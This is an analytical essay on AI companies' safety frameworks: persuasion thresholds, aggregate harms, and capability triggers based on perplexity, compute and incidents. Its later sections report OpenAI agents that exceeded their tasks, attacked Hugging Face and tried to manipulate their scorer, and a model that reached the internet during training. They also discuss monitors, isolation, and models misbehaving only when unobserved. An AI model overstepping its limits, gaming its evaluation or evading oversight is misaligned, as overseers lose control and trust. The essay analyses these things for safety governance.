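An AI company could allow exploits only for users who have permission to test the system. Permission is usually what distinguishes defenders from attackers, and it is often easier to check than intent. Website owners already prove control of a site to other online services by placing a code on it, and an AI company could accept the same proof before its model tests that site. This would let the dentist's computer firm check the practice's server without joining a special programme, while blocking someone with a list of 100,000 strangers' servers.

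OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. According to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*, it restricts high-risk tools in Daybreak Red to approved network addresses and applies extra oversight where critical infrastructure is involved. The importance of the target then affects how much oversight OpenAI applies, but doesn't have to determine whether a model counts as dangerous.

Proof of permission wouldn't work for flaws in shared software. A researcher has every right to test Linux on her own laptop, but the resulting exploit may work on millions of other machines. Vetted access is hard to avoid for that kind of research, and researchers should preferably have to report what the model finds to the software's maintainers.

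A scammer who wins victims' trust through thousands of automated conversations needs no exploit, so neither of OpenAI's cyber thresholds clearly covers this kind of fraud. Safeguards against it would also interfere very little with the work of people who protect computer systems. Security teams send fake phishing emails to train staff, but they have no reason to run tens of thousands of false accounts or move strangers' money. Meta's decision to name mass fraud separately is therefore sensible, and other companies could copy it.

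## Should persuasion and slowly accumulating harms count?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025, and five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Experiments have since found that AI systems are more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations, though most of the effect fades within months. Like fraud, sexual deepfakes and self-harm after chatbot conversations, persuasion does harm that builds up across many people. Companies can often correct such harms after they appear, which is a fair reason to treat them differently from a pandemic, but only if someone is measuring them.

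### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google DeepMind added it

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Strong persuasion is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as one-to-one conversations with voters. OpenAI worried that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. It defined four levels:

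| Level | What the model's content can match | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, since such articles are already common |
| Medium | A typical op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Cheap help for biased journalism, campaigns and scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | No human equivalent: it could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states and extraction of secrets |

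OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower after safeguards, so a High score for persuasion would have blocked a release.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Its only explanation was brief. Persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", according to the passage the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Mowshowitz could find only one criterion that explained the decision, the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

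He accepts the logic of that test, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation. But he argues that persuasion may not be such a harm, because persuaded people may no longer want to undo it.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions that week in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. He wondered whether OpenAI was only chasing revenue, but offered no evidence. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. Her objection also applies to OpenAI's severity test, under which harm to a child would not count unless thousands of others suffered too.

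Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might drop risks just as their models were getting close to posing them. Her concern fits this case well, because the 2023 rule could have stopped a release and its replacements contain no such rule.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about ambiguity. As Goldman and Kahn note, researchers at Cornell and MIT found that chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories, which most people would consider a good use of persuasion.

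In a similar dispute, some members of the European Parliament complained that a draft of the EU's Code of Practice had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. However, the final Code does cover manipulation.

Google DeepMind announced its threshold in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that it builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. A model reaches the threshold if, by interacting with people, it could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts the company has identified. These changes must also result in extra expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.

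Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The company doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so outsiders can't tell whether an election, a medical decision or an investment would count.

Google DeepMind recommends protecting the weights of a model that reaches the threshold against insiders and well-resourced groups other than states. It argues against costlier protection because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society can defend itself. If Mowshowitz is right about OpenAI's reason, OpenAI removed the category because of much the same observation. Google DeepMind kept the test and limited only one of the safeguards. Its approach is better, because a company that keeps testing can find out if its assumption about slow harm was wrong.

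In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described how it tests models for manipulation. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to a comparison condition without AI or to a model that steers them, explicitly or not. Afterwards, they measure attitudes again, along with behaviour. They assess how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it.

### AI against champion debaters

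The most thorough test of AI persuasion came after both companies had made their decisions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 conversations. The preprint first appeared in June, and its current version includes a follow-up survey from September.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with someone trying to persuade them, without being told whether it was an AI or a human, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in rating with those of a control group who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

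The human side had several advantages. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win £1,000. Most later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
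|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by giving people more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, with the average falling from about 37 to 12.

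Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly couldn't tell when their partner was giving them false information. A company therefore can't rely on users to notice a dishonest campaign.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, which makes the ratio much less certain than the AI's lead of nearly 15 pence.

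In September, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, most of them about ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

### From a conversation to mass harm

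These results don't show that AI persuasion can cause harm on the scale that safety frameworks cover. The participants discussed ordinary policies or gave pennies to a good cause. They were also paid to take part, whereas a real campaign would have to get strangers to talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a message's reach can matter more than its persuasiveness.

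But once people are willing to talk, AI makes persuading them much cheaper. The researchers paid canvassers £140 an hour, and at that rate a million 14-minute conversations would cost about £33 million. A campaign could presumably run them with a chatbot for far less, and the chatbot would be more persuasive. OpenAI was worried about this kind of cheap, skilled persuasion in 2023.

On OpenAI's old scale, the models in the study clearly exceeded Medium, since they shifted opinions almost three times as far as ordinary people did. They fell far short of Critical, which required persuading "almost anyone". Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, which is a large share but not close to everyone. Whether the models reached High depends on how persuasive a "country-wide change agent" is in a conversation, and OpenAI never set a figure for that. Under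 the old rules, the company would at least have had to decide whether such a model reached High before releasing it.

The effect faded, which weakens Mowshowitz's argument that persuasion may be impossible to undo. Most of these people drifted back towards their earlier opinions without anyone correcting them. But decisions people make while persuaded can have lasting effects. If a voter changes her mind in May and changes it back the following March, any vote she cast in between still counts, and a victim of fraud doesn't get his savings back when he stops believing the fraudster. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would make the effect last longer, which matters because many people use chatbots every week.

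The study also shows that researchers can measure persuasion, although doing so took about seven months of data collection and thousands of participants. No company could repeat that before every release. A shorter test might count the factual claims a model makes, since the number of claims predicted persuasion well across the 13 groups of humans and AI systems in the first two experiments. This count could be a first filter, with human trials for models that score unusually high. It wouldn't measure whether a model persuades by flattery or emotional pressure, so it couldn't replace tests like Google DeepMind's.

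### Fifty deaths or a small chance of 100,000

Most of the damage from fraud, sexual deepfakes, overdoses and self-harm after chatbot conversations comes from very many separate events. Each event falls far below every severity threshold, and laws that cover only harm from a "single incident" exclude the combined total.

If a chatbot has 500 million users and increases each user's risk of dying in a given year by one in ten million, it causes about 50 deaths a year. Suppose the same model also creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. The framework covers only the attack, so if every death matters equally, it seems to prioritize the smaller expected harm.

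This aggregation argument is serious. Its figures are invented but not absurd. To reject the conclusion, a company has to explain why expected deaths are the wrong measure or why the estimate of 10 is too low.

One reply is that the estimate leaves out larger disasters. Suppose there is also a 1-in-100,000 chance of 10 million deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion. These add 100 and 1,000 expected deaths a year, raising the total from 10 to 1,110. Statisticians say a distribution has a fat tail when its rarest events are so large that they dominate the average. But the result depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as disasters get larger. If each disaster were 1,000 times less likely than the one before, rather than 10 times, the total would be only about 11.

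Nobody knows these probabilities, and uncertainty can also raise the estimate. A company might be 90% confident that the yearly chance of the first attack is 1 in 10,000 but think there is a 10% chance that it is really 1 in 100. The expected toll is then 109 deaths, more than twice that of the ordinary harm. If the worse possibility were 1 in 1,000, the expected toll would be only 19. The ranking can therefore depend on the company's guess about how far off its estimate might be. This uncertainty supports caution about catastrophes, but it is a weak reason to ignore 50 deaths that are already happening.

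Some disasters also do damage that a death toll doesn't measure. After 50 separate deaths, hospitals, courts and governments still work and can learn from what happened. A catastrophe that destroyed those institutions would make every later problem harder to solve, and human extinction would also prevent any future generations. That is a good reason to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, but the reason applies much less to an attack that killed a few thousand people, which OpenAI's framework also covers.

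The most practical reply is that people can correct a gradual harm, whereas a pandemic might leave them no chance to. If a company noticed the 50 deaths after a year and halved the yearly toll each year from then on, the total would never exceed 100. But if nobody noticed for ten years, it would reach 500. Noticing requires someone to connect thousands of scattered events, so a company that relies on this reply should be looking for those connections.

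Testing before release would not find these deaths. Researchers would need to run about a thousand one-year trials, each with 10,000 users, to expect to see one. Even after release, it is hard to know which deaths the model caused, because some people would have harmed themselves anyway and the model may also persuade others to get help. Companies need data on how people use the product, ideally alongside health records that outside researchers can study.

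The number of deaths each safeguard would prevent also matters. Strong safeguards that removed 90% of the risk of the first attack would save nine expected lives a year. Measures against the ordinary harm would match that by preventing 18% of its 50 deaths. How hard that is depends on the harm, and a company can't tell without trying some measures and counting the results.

A count of deaths gives almost no weight to sexual deepfakes. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, a rate that would have added up to roughly 160,000 in a day. There is no agreed way to convert the humiliation they cause into deaths or dollars, so a framework that includes such harms needs a separate threshold for them, such as a number of victims.

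### Slow causes of sudden disasters

A gradual process can also end in catastrophe. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that the frameworks overlook this. The paper treats a framework as a measuring instrument that a company uses to estimate the risk of catastrophe, which it can't observe, from things it can, such as test results. If the company defines catastrophe too narrowly, even perfect tests will measure the wrong thing.

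Kasirzadeh mainly criticized the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened without it. She objected that several models together could cause harm that none could cause alone. An attacker might combine models that are each safe, or automation in many fields might gradually leave society fragile.

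She also objects to the word "directly". AI could set off an arms race that makes war more likely, or misinformation campaigns could slowly erode trust in democratic institutions until social order broke down. No one could trace either outcome to a single answer from one model.

The companies have accepted part of this argument. Anthropic's current definition no longer requires direct causation and includes the destabilisation of global systems, which could happen gradually. Google DeepMind's thresholds for automated AI research also address an indirect cause of harm. But neither company has a threshold for the slow breakdown of trust that Kasirzadeh describes. The closest is Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold, which applies to what one model can do.

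The problem of several models acting together is still open. When Google DeepMind decides whether to release a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, it may consider whether rivals already offer similar capabilities with weaker safeguards. That baseline moves as rivals release new models, which allows the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

Kasirzadeh is more convincing about the gap than about how to fill it. She suggests simulating how models interact and tracing long causal chains, but concedes that such predictions would be enormously complex. Some of her examples don't suit a capability threshold. For example, the climate effect of AI's energy use depends mainly on how much computing people do, not on whether a model has a dangerous capability. Her proposal to add separate risk frameworks and regulation alongside the existing policies would suit harms of this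 kind better.

### What the other policies promise

Companies answer that a safety framework is only one of their protections. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say that their other practices deal with risks outside their frameworks.

These protections are real, and they suit slow harms in one important way. Investigators who watch how people use a model can find a fraud ring or an influence operation that no test before release would have predicted. OpenAI is probably right that monitoring works better than testing against many influence operations. But a company promises much less about a harm when it moves it out of the framework:

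| Policy | Testing before release | Publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework, on persuasion | Yes, against four levels | Findings published with major models | Yes, if the score stayed above Medium |
| OpenAI's replacements, as announced in April 2025 | None promised | None promised | None promised |
| OpenAI's legal document, on manipulation | No risk tiers; prefers monitoring after release | A public summary of its approach | A general rule against unacceptable risk |
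| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, on manipulation | Yes, before the first outside release of a new frontier model | Aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | Yes, until a governance body accepts the remaining risk |
| Anthropic, on harms outside its framework | None promised in the framework | None promised in the framework | None promised in the framework |

Google DeepMind's commitment is the strongest of the current ones. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, the company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. It doesn't commit to publishing the safety case. For manipulation below the threshold, it relies on its other practices, as the other companies do.

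OpenAI could still stop a release over manipulation. In its legal document of May 2026, the company says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it lists manipulation among those risks. But it currently estimates the likelihood and severity of harm only for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) also describes the Preparedness Framework, which still leaves persuasion out, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Until the company says how much manipulation would be unacceptable, its staff have no clear point at which to invoke the rule.

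## Can safeguards be triggered without naming a harm in advance?

Any list of harms can miss a danger nobody has thought of. A company can avoid relying on a list by tying safeguards to a model's general ability, to what the company does with the model, or to incidents. OpenAI proposed limits on general ability in November 2026, after an incident in July had already led it to pause training. These triggers can cover unforeseen dangers, but they don't specify which safeguards engineers should build. Incidents are also a poor trigger for harms whose first occurrence may be the catastrophe.

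### Limits on general ability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building a model beyond each limit. The limits could change as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's concern, which doesn't depend on any particular weapon or crime, is that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding.

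OpenAI wants to measure ability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI takes text the model hasn't trained on and averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. This average is called log-perplexity, and a lower score means better prediction.

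The scores and abilities in this table come from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column gives each score as an average (geometric mean) probability, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What OpenAI saw at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
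| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Not yet known |

Pachocki says it wasn't obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. This uncertainty is a good reason to have at least one trigger that doesn't depend on a list of harms. It also makes the trigger hard to set, because nobody can tell whether 0.70 is a sensible limit without knowing what a model will be able to do at that score. Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

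The first test would be monitorability, or whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One current method is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. Pachocki would have developers stay within the limit until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to this kind of monitoring.

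One way to test for such a milestone would be to train 100 copies of a model to misbehave secretly, each in a different way, and require the monitors to catch 95 of them. That would be a clear standard, but it would only show how well the monitors catch the kinds of misbehaviour the testers had thought of. A model could also be easy to monitor and still help a user make a weapon. The company would see this happening but would still need a classifier to block the answer.

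### Is perplexity a good enough measure?

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* sets out:

- Labs use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their scores.
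- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and close to it, smaller gains in prediction mean larger leaps in ability.

The third weakness is the most serious for a safety limit. A company could stop just short of the limit in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. It could then train the model to reason, making it much more capable without crossing the limit. Because of the fourth weakness, evenly spaced limits would become less strict as the score falls. If the lowest possible score were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.75 would close a quarter of the remaining distance to that minimum, while an equal drop from 0.70 would close half.

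InfoCom notes that outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because the scores come from the company's internal code. An independent body could fix much of this by keeping its own secret test text and scoring every lab's models per character rather than per token, since labs divide text into tokens differently. But even a fair comparison of how well models predict text would miss what a model gains from learning to reason.

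Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one measure among several. He quotes a METR staff member who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing AI development but thinks it is much better than computation alone.

### Computation and the speed of research

The EU AI Act already uses computation as a trigger, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, more reliably than anyone can estimate a model's abilities. But a fixed threshold covers less over time as developers learn to do more with the same computation. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, they become three times as efficient, so a model that took 10^25 operations to train would take about a third as many a year later and a ninth as many the year after. It would then fall below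 the threshold despite being just as capable, a problem that a trigger based on perplexity doesn't have.

The European compute threshold only determines which models a company must assess for the risks on the European list, so it also doesn't replace a list of harms. OpenAI relies on legal compute thresholds in its compliance document but not in its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is based on the pace of AI progress, regardless of how anyone uses the result. But it applies only if automation causes the faster pace, while a limit on perplexity would apply to progress from any source. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's scores improved much faster in 2026, and that the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computation, and only partly to automation. A similar acceleration at Anthropic might not cross its threshold,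 even though the people overseeing the models would have just as little time to keep up.

The two measures have different gaps, so a company could use both. Better reasoning might show up in Anthropic's measure of progress but not in perplexity. Anthropic's threshold also covers expected progress, while perplexity is measured on an existing model.

### Triggers based on what the company does

A company can also tie safeguards to an activity, such as starting a training run or giving a new model to its own staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes several legal requirements that work this way. He considers a full pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants development to go slowly enough to be safe.

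Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes regulation proposed by Anthropic's CEO. Developers would have to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. After building a significantly more capable model, they would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve its successor, so that human researchers could study it. A regulator could extend the wait. Regulators could also block the training or deployment of any model that reached a given level of ability without the safety and security appropriate to that level.

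Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the proposed minimum. During that time, staff can use the model for security and safety research if the company has confirmed that it is safe to use internally, but they cannot use it for research to make the next generation more capable.

A waiting period is simple to enforce, and nobody has to predict a harm first. But researchers can still miss something in 90 days, and a regulator with no sign of danger would find it hard to justify an extension. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz makes a related objection to compulsory risk reports, which he thinks a company could easily game. He cites Anthropic's separate compliance document as a warning. Even if a trigger forces a company to produce a report at the right time, the report may be poor.

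Amodei's last proposal is close to OpenAI's, but he wants regulators to enforce the limits, while OpenAI doesn't specify how enforcement would work or what role governments would play. Both companies have also slowed their own work. OpenAI has paused training after incidents. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

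### What OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned tasks and attacked unrelated targets, including Hugging Face. They also tried to manipulate the system scoring them. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports Amodei's view that the incident did little tangible damage, but that more capable systems could do far more harm by behaving the same way.

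The breach fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, yet it changed how the company works more than most threshold crossings have. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OpenAI paused some work with models that could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI also introduced stricter isolation and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In August, it announced it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

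According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident led to a trigger based on general ability, which will apply to later models whether or not they misbehave.

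Besides the breach, Constantin cites the fact that Astra was approaching the Critical cyber threshold as a reason for the rewrite, so an ordinary capability threshold also helped prompt it. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have changed after the breach alone.

A smaller incident in September is better evidence that incidents can work as triggers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training got limited internet access through a flaw in the network's settings, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. No report of the incident mentions serious damage, but the flaw shows that OpenAI's repairs after July were incomplete.

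OpenAI described its new arrangements on 18 November in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The safeguards depend on what stage a model has reached:

- During research, frontier models train without live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. If monitoring finds that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.
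- During internal use, staff can connect a model to the internet, company messages and code, which raises the risk. OpenAI then relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring for leaks or attempts to get around restrictions.
- After release, OpenAI also has to guard against misuse by customers.

The first two sets of safeguards would help against many kinds of harm. Cutting off a model's internet access works the same way whether it would otherwise have attacked a hospital or copied itself to another computer.

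OpenAI chose how to respond after each incident, so a different leadership might have continued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the State of California, which is suing the company, alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The incidents may vary greatly in seriousness, but if the number is even roughly right, most of them led to no publicly known pause.

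A rule written in advance would be more dependable. For example, if a model gained access to an outside system without permission, the rule could require the company to pause similar runs until it had found the cause and an outside group had checked the fix. OpenAI has already agreed to give four outside groups access to its internal work. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

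### Does small misuse come first?

The argument for using incidents as triggers assumes that small misuse will appear before large misuse. Most people who misuse a model are unskilled or want something minor, so a company should see many small cases before a disaster and have time to respond. If so, the company could avoid restricting millions of harmless users to prevent harms that may never happen.

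How often this works depends on how many events are catastrophic and how many of the small ones the company notices. Suppose that misuse events happen one after another, independently, and that each is either small or catastrophic. The table gives the chance that the company notices at least one small event before the first catastrophe, using invented figures:

| Events that are catastrophic | Small events the company notices | Chance of a warning first |
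|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | All | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 9% |

Fraud and sexual deepfakes are like the first two rows. They happen constantly, victims complain, and a company that responds to the first thousand cases can prevent most of the rest. Ordinary cybercrime also fits this pattern fairly well, although victims may not know that the attacker used AI. For these harms, incidents may be a better trigger than pre-release tests, because those tests are difficult and the early damage is limited.

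Biological weapons are closer to the last row. Few groups try to make them, and those groups hide their work. The first success could start a pandemic. There may still be warnings, such as the accounts Anthropic blocked in September over research that could have supported biological weapons. But the company found those accounts by looking for such research, so it had already named the harm.

A warning isn't enough if the catastrophe follows too quickly for the lab to respond. OpenAI announced its new monitoring about a month after the July breach, and needed more repairs in September. That pace may be acceptable for fraud, but it is too slow if a second group attacks a week after the first.

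It is less clear whether this argument applies to loss of control. The Hugging Face breach is the kind of early, limited failure we would expect from this argument, and OpenAI learned from it. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current methods of checking their alignment to become less effective. A more capable model might misbehave only when it could avoid notice. The number of visible incidents would then fall as the danger grew, and a company that relied on incidents would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

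### What the missing list costs

If a trigger doesn't name a harm, a company that reaches it knows that it needs stronger safeguards but not which ones. Suppose the trigger is a log-perplexity of 0.70. When a model reaches it, engineers can lock down the model's weights, isolate its training and release it in stages without knowing what it might do. But they can't build a classifier for biological weapons until someone has specified which biology questions it should block. General triggers therefore suit protection against theft and loss of control much better than protection against misuse.

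General limits also burden models that may be harmless. If a model trained mainly to translate literature crossed one, its developer might have to pay for safeguards as costly as OpenAI's new monitoring, even if the model knew almost no chemistry. The developer could ask for an exemption, but it would have to show which harms the model can't cause, and for that it would again need a list of harms.

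A general limit can also miss a dangerous model. A small system trained only on biological data, with far fewer than 10^25 operations, might predict ordinary text badly yet be very good at designing a harmful protein. Only a trigger specific to biology would catch it before someone misused it.
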